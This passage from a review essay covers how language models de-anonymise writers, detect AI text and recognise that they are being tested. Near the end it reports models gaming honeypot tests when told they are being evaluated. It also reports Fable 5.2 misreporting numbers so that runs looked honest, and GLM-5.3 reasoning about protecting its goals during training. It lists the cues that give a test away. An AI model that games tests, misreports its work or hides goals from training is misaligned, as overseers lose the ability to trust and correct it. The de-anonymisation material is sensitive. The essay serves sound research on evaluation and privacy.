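| Extraction and search | 26.3 | 16.1 | 4.4 |
| Extraction, search and verification | 54.2 | 50.0 | 45.1 |

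The baseline adapts the Netflix attack to 332 professional attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. Its best guess was correct for 5.1% of the profiles, but the method could not separate correct guesses from incorrect ones, so almost none remained when high precision was required. Verification makes the largest difference at 99% precision, where it raises recall tenfold.

These people had not hidden the link between their accounts, and somebody hiding a second account would presumably reveal less. The researchers acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for this reason. They also split Reddit users' histories in two and tried to match the halves. When the halves were at least a year apart, the method matched about a third of users at 99% precision, in a pool of 10,000. When the only information was opinions about films, recall was 8.5% at 90% precision,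 ranging from 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both halves to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

In all of these tests the right answer was somewhere in the pool. Outside a test, many anonymous accounts have no counterpart there, and every match the method proposes for them is wrong. If π is the share of accounts that do have a counterpart, then

precision = πR / (πR + πM + (1 − π)F)

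where R is recall, M is the rate of wrong matches for accounts with a counterpart, and F is the rate of matches for accounts without one. Lermen and colleagues estimate that the method would keep about 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a counterpart.

That estimate is much less secure than the others. It relies on 5,000 test accounts without a counterpart, and at such a low π, one false match among them would have cut precision to about 4%, so there must have been none at the chosen threshold. But finding none in 5,000 is compatible with a false-match rate as high as about 6 in 10,000, which would leave precision below 2%. The evidence for the method is therefore good when an investigator has reason to think the person is in the pool, but poor for a search through everybody.

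### Who is exposed

Whistleblowers are especially easy to identify because there are few candidates. An employer with 500 staff starts with a one-in-500 chance for each person, and nine independent cues, each twice as likely if that person wrote the text as if someone else did, are enough to reach even odds. The employer also has everyone's emails for comparison. Gwern made a similar point in 2024 about people who post nothing in public, since the authorities can often obtain their messages. Reviewers face a related risk because the people they review can often guess which few specialists might have written the report. Desai and colleagues found that a single review can be enough for a model to name its writer.

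Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Li examined 24 of the scientists and identified six by matching their descriptions of projects to published papers. Lermen and colleagues later gave 33 of the transcripts to an agent with web search, which correctly identified nine scientists by their count. For two more transcripts, it named people whose published careers didn't match, and it gave no name for the remaining 22. Nobody can fully verify these matches without asking the scientists. In a related test on Hacker News profiles, the agent cost between one and four dollars per person.

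A company could also collect the information through conversation. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot with a hidden instruction to find out its users' location, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were instructed to keep these facts private. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot correctly identified 60.3% of locations, 49.6% of ages and 67.9% of sexes. Because the users were simulated, the figures are only a rough guide to what real people would reveal.

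### Disguising a text

Ordinary anonymisation software removes names, places, dates and similar items. When Staab and colleagues ran a commercial tool from Microsoft over the Reddit comments in their study, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from about 86% to 55%. For the traits that were easiest to infer, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%, but for traits of middling difficulty it fell only from 77.9% to 64.2%. *Beyond PII* (2025) also found that such tools are not very effective against indirect clues, such as a landmark that reveals a city.

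A language model can also rewrite the indirect clues. Lermen and colleagues cite a later study by Staab and others in which models anonymised text while keeping it useful. They also cite two studies in which contextual details still revealed sensitive attributes after explicit identifiers were removed. Rewriting helps more when the wording, rather than the content, identifies the writer, and in tests by Desai and colleagues it protected private reviews better than papers or stories. Removing every revealing detail may leave a writer with little to say, which is a serious problem for a whistleblower whose evidence consists of such details.

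In 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, publicly tested a disguise of this kind. He announced that he had published a document of medium importance to Ethereum under another name sometime in the decade, and challenged readers to find it. Someone did, with an AI's help, and Buterin confirmed the answer. He had written the document in Chinese in 2024, translated it into English with a language model on his own computer, and corrected the translation by hand. According to Buterin, the AI picked up on his intellectual habits and his way of explaining mathematics and algorithms, which the disguise had not changed.

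The result is evidence against relying on a change of wording to stay anonymous, but the searchers had unusual advantages. Buterin is among the best-known writers on Ethereum. He had told them that the document existed and roughly how important it was, and he estimated that only 200 to 2,000 documents were at least as important. He could also confirm the right answer, while someone searching for a real anonymous author might never learn which of several plausible guesses was correct. He did not report how many wrong documents people proposed.

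Lermen and colleagues also cite a study by Nyffenegger and others in which models re-identified many people from Wikipedia text but struggled with anonymised court rulings, even though a ruling can describe a person's affairs at length. A text can evidently contain many facts about someone without revealing who they are, if those facts appear nowhere else under the person's name.

### Whether the law protects inferred traits

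The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Staab and colleagues argue that all eight attributes in their study qualify, because someone could combine them with other information to identify the writer. A trait inferred about a known person is more clearly personal data, because it relates to someone already identified.

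It is harder to say whether pseudonymous text is personal data. The EU Court of Justice considered this in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that a personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it. But it also held that pseudonymised comments are not always personal data for every holder. That depends on whether the holder has means of identifying the writer that someone is reasonably likely to use.

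Under EU law, whether a means of identification is reasonably likely to be used depends partly on its cost, the time it takes and the available technology. An agent can now sometimes complete, for a few dollars, an investigation that once took hours of skilled work, which makes its use easier to call reasonably likely. If so, more pseudonymous text will count as personal data as models improve, even when the company holding it has no list of names. The court did not rule on language models, however, so this conclusion is an extension of its reasoning.

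## Inferring tests, evaluators and the model's own text

A prompt also has an author and a purpose, so a model can apply the same inference to the person using it. *Truesight* argues that if a model can tell from subtle cues who is asking, in what context and why, it has some of what it needs to behave differently in a test than in real use. Even a carefully sanitised question is a sample of somebody's writing, and its wording, syntax and typos may reveal more than the questioner intended. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that its current task is a test, which it needs before it can game the test. The essay therefore calls truesight a necessary basis for the more advanced forms of evaluation awareness.

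A model may recognise a test without truesight, because its training data contained the questions or because the prompt mentions a benchmark. Recognising a test also may not change how the model behaves. How much truesight matters for testing therefore depends on how well models recognise tests from the text alone, and on how much their behaviour changes when they do.

### Recognising AI text

A model can also infer from its own output that an AI is writing, because each token it generates becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. This is what janus meant by saying that a model truesights itself. Suppose that each token is on average 1% more likely if the model is the writer than if a person is. If the tokens were independent, a thousand of them would favour the model by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000 to one. Real tokens are far from independent, but longer outputs should still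 give stronger evidence. A base model that infers that an AI is writing should continue the text as AI-written texts continue, and drift away from the human author it began by imitating.

Models of late 2026 are good at telling AI text from human text. Desai and colleagues tested ten models on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, and asked separately who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon were right about the prose 94–95% of the time and about the ideas 89–90% of the time. IdeaLens, a detector trained to recognise AI ideas, reached 87%. Carbon mistook human prose for an AI's in only one of the 9,687 English documents reliably known to be human.

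This ability has grown quickly. In a sample of 860 documents, accuracy on prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to 94% for Fable 5.2. The hardest texts were those in which an AI had written up or edited a person's ideas, and Fable 5.2 scored 81% on them. Some of these were hard because the test counted even very light editing as AI prose. In the most lightly edited version of one collection, the AI had changed a median of 2% of the words.

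Opus 5.5 occasionally argued that a text must be human because a date in it preceded language models. When it used this argument on human texts that an AI had rewritten, its accuracy on prose fell from 80% to 35%. But changing every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents altered no more of its verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did, so dates rarely determined its verdicts.

### Recognising a lab, a model and oneself

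Telling one AI from another is harder. Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models from 11 labs, then asked five models to name the source of each text without giving them a list of candidates. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model asked | Lab, for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Lab, for texts from the other eight | Model family, all texts | Exact model, all texts |
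|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 41.0 | 10.7 |
| Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 31.6 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 | 27.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

The three best models described the large labs' styles in similar terms. They associated GPT with hedged claims and a missing Oxford comma; Claude with dry wit, quiet endings and spaces around dashes; and Gemini with clichés, invented sources and a mix of curly and straight quotation marks.

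These styles last longer than any one model. Opus 5.5 recognised the labs behind GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, although both came out after it did. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of the texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same lab instead.

Developers collect most of a model's training text before the model exists, so that text includes a lot of writing by the model's predecessors and almost none of its own. If a new model judges its own writing as it judges other texts, it should recognise its lab's style but mistake itself for an earlier model. Some models might even name the wrong lab. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, to Claude. Anthropic has accused both companies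 of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, and a separate stylometric analysis by Desai and colleagues found the same shift towards Claude's style.

A model might also recognise its own text by how predictable it finds it, which would not require having read any of it before. If *p* stands for the model's probabilities and *q* for those of whatever produced a text, the model's average surprise at the text is

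H(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) measures how varied the source's writing is. KL(q ‖ p) measures how much the source differs from the model, and it is zero when the source is the model itself. If the model and another source are equally varied, the model's own text is therefore easier for it to predict. The model may not be able to use this difference when asked who wrote a text. Text by another writer can also be easy to predict if it has little variety.

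In earlier studies of self-recognition, models chose between a few sources, which is much easier than naming one with no list. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own news summaries from other writers' at better than chance, and that models that did this better also favoured their own summaries more. The newer evidence includes only an indirect check on self-recognition. Desai and colleagues compared two models as detectors on new stories, and both scored GPT-6.1 Sol's stories above Claude Opus 5.5's. Self-recognition might instead have led each model to single out its own stories.

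### Recognising a test

Models have remarked on being tested since at least 2024, when Claude 3 Opus speculated during a retrieval task that someone had inserted the text it was looking for "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". The *Situational Awareness Dataset*, which Laine and others published that year, included the first widely used measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use, a task based on short excerpts. The dataset covers seven parts of situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running.

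In 2025, Needham and others replaced the excerpts with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They reported results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen case of real use. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The best of nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.83, below a simple human baseline of 0.92. On agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, the best score was 0.95.

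Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated both the transcripts and the method in *EvalDetectBench*. They used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the model under study up to five questions about each. A typical question was whether the requester needed a task done or wanted to measure the model. The score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Across twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each closed family did best. Gemini scored lower than it had in 2025, which shows how much these results depend on the transcripts, so the 0.89 can't be compared with the earlier human baseline. It also doesn't apply to Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, which came later.

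A model with an AUROC of 0.89 would still raise many false alarms in ordinary use. If the scores for tests and real use followed two normal curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged half of the tests would also flag about 4% of real conversations. If one conversation in a hundred were a test, the model would raise about eight false alarms for every test it recognised.

Several features can reveal that a task is a test. Li and colleagues ask whether the phrasing is spontaneous, whether the follow-ups react to what came before, whether the requester seems to know the right answer already, and whether a subtle mistake would harm anyone. Different questions can produce opposite verdicts, apparently because a task can look useful and still look like part of a test suite. On transcripts from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic professional tasks, and from a small version of the coding benchmark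 SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 almost never said the motive was to measure a model. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it said a test at least 89% of the time.

The AI's style also affects how much a transcript seems like real use. Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's transcripts of real use, and every judge rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none. Having another model rewrite up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. A study whose tests and real conversations come from different models may therefore partly measure how well models recognize AI styles.

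Asking a model whether it is being tested can also suggest a test to it. This doesn't affect AUROC if the suggestion raises all scores equally, but it does if the scores of ambiguous real conversations rise more. A model could also answer dishonestly. Probes of a model's activations don't require asking it anything. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models, and in each model the probe at the best layer separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

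Developers' own reports use other measures. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card (its report on safety tests) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found that the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Such counts are a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because it can do so without mentioning it. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic instead had an investigator with interpretability tools examine transcripts of automated audits, and a judge rate the findings from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, meaning that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%.

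Models can also infer that they are in training. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, describe transcripts in which the model considered that training might reinforce what it was about to do, although the environments mentioned neither training nor future models. They noticed this only occasionally. The model seemed to want to protect goals its developers would share, but the same reasoning could help a model with other goals preserve them by behaving well until training ended.

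Some of this recognition probably comes from reading about tests, which are well documented online. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes removing details of specific tests, training environments and oversight mechanisms from the training data of potentially dangerous models. The argument is conceptual so far. Filtering would make a known benchmark harder to recognise, but it would do less to hide cues such as an unnaturally tidy request, which a model can learn to notice from ordinary conversations.

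### Acting on the recognition

When a model recognises a test, the results are misleading only if that recognition changes its behaviour. cheema calls behaving the same either way "evaluation invariance" and objects that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The 43% could include choices that made the model look safer than it is, choices that made it look worse, and trivial ones. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks a simulated action has no consequences.

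Li and colleagues cite three groups, including Anthropic, that changed a model's behaviour on safety-related tasks by strengthening or suppressing the directions in its activations associated with being tested.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a simpler experiment from November 2026. It used a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut that the model is not supposed to take. One version of the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went from 57% to 53%.

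The prompt told the model that this was a test, so the result shows a response to being tested, not truesight. The model might not even have been trying to look good, since mentioning measured behaviour could also hint that shortcuts are unwelcome. A line that discouraged shortcuts without mentioning a test would help to separate these explanations. Fable 5.1's small change suggests that the newer model responds differently to being told about a test.

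peralice's wider results are ambiguous in a similar way. On a benchmark still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Some of Fable 5.2's runs looked honest only because it had misreported the numbers used in its code. On a task from the public benchmark TerminalBench 4.0, which had exploitable flaws but was not a honeypot, it did cheat. It may have recognised the honeypots as tests, or training may have taught it to avoid that kind of shortcut in particular. peralice called work done in a couple of days "very tentative" and withdrew the post's first title, "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid", after a comment by Tim Hua raised doubts about it.

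### One skill or several

If naming authors and recognising tests were one skill, models getting better at naming authors would be a warning that they were also getting better at recognising tests. The main studies can't settle whether it is one skill, because they tested different models. None of the five models that Desai and colleagues asked to name human authors was among the twelve that Li and colleagues tested, so nobody can correlate the two sets of scores.

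A strong correlation between naming authors and recognising tests would be little evidence of a specific link between them, because newer models are better at most things. Across 61 models, Desai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between general capability and accuracy at telling AI text from human text. If naming authors and recognising tests each correlated with general capability at 0.9 and had no other connection, they would correlate with each other at 0.81. A useful comparison would have to control for general capability.

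Differences between equally recent models suggest that truesight is several skills. GPT-6.1 Sol is almost as good as Fable 5.2 at deciding whether a person or an AI wrote a text's prose, scoring 93% compared with 94%. Yet it named the right lab for only 23% of AI texts, compared with Fable 5.2's 60%, and was less than half as accurate at naming the ICML reviewers. Recognising a test may itself involve more than one skill, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues from evidence on open models. The skills also draw on different knowledge, since a model needs to have read a writer to name them and needs to know what tests look like to recognise one.

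*Truesight* proposes a benchmark that would separate some of these skills. Models would infer writers' traits and pick an author from a list, then repeat both tasks after the text had been paraphrased, its names masked or its sentences shuffled. Texts by recruited writers whose work was never public would show how much depends on memory, and conventional stylometry and human judges would provide baselines. The essay's author had not begun to build the benchmark. None of the proposed tasks involves recognising tests, so the benchmark would need one that does before it could check the essay's argument about evaluation awareness.

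A model could also behave differently depending on who is running a test. Safety researchers who publish a lot online are among the people it is most likely to recognise, and it may use clues other than their style. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address when attributing a text the account holder had written. They tested whether models could name people, but not whether models then treated them differently. The closest evidence is about traits rather than identity, and comes from the hiring experiments in which cues to an applicant's race or sex changed a model's decisions. To test for an effect of identity, an experimenter could give a model the same requests in the words of a safety researcher it can name and in those of an equally technical writer it cannot name, then compare its behaviour. The prompts would contain no account details.
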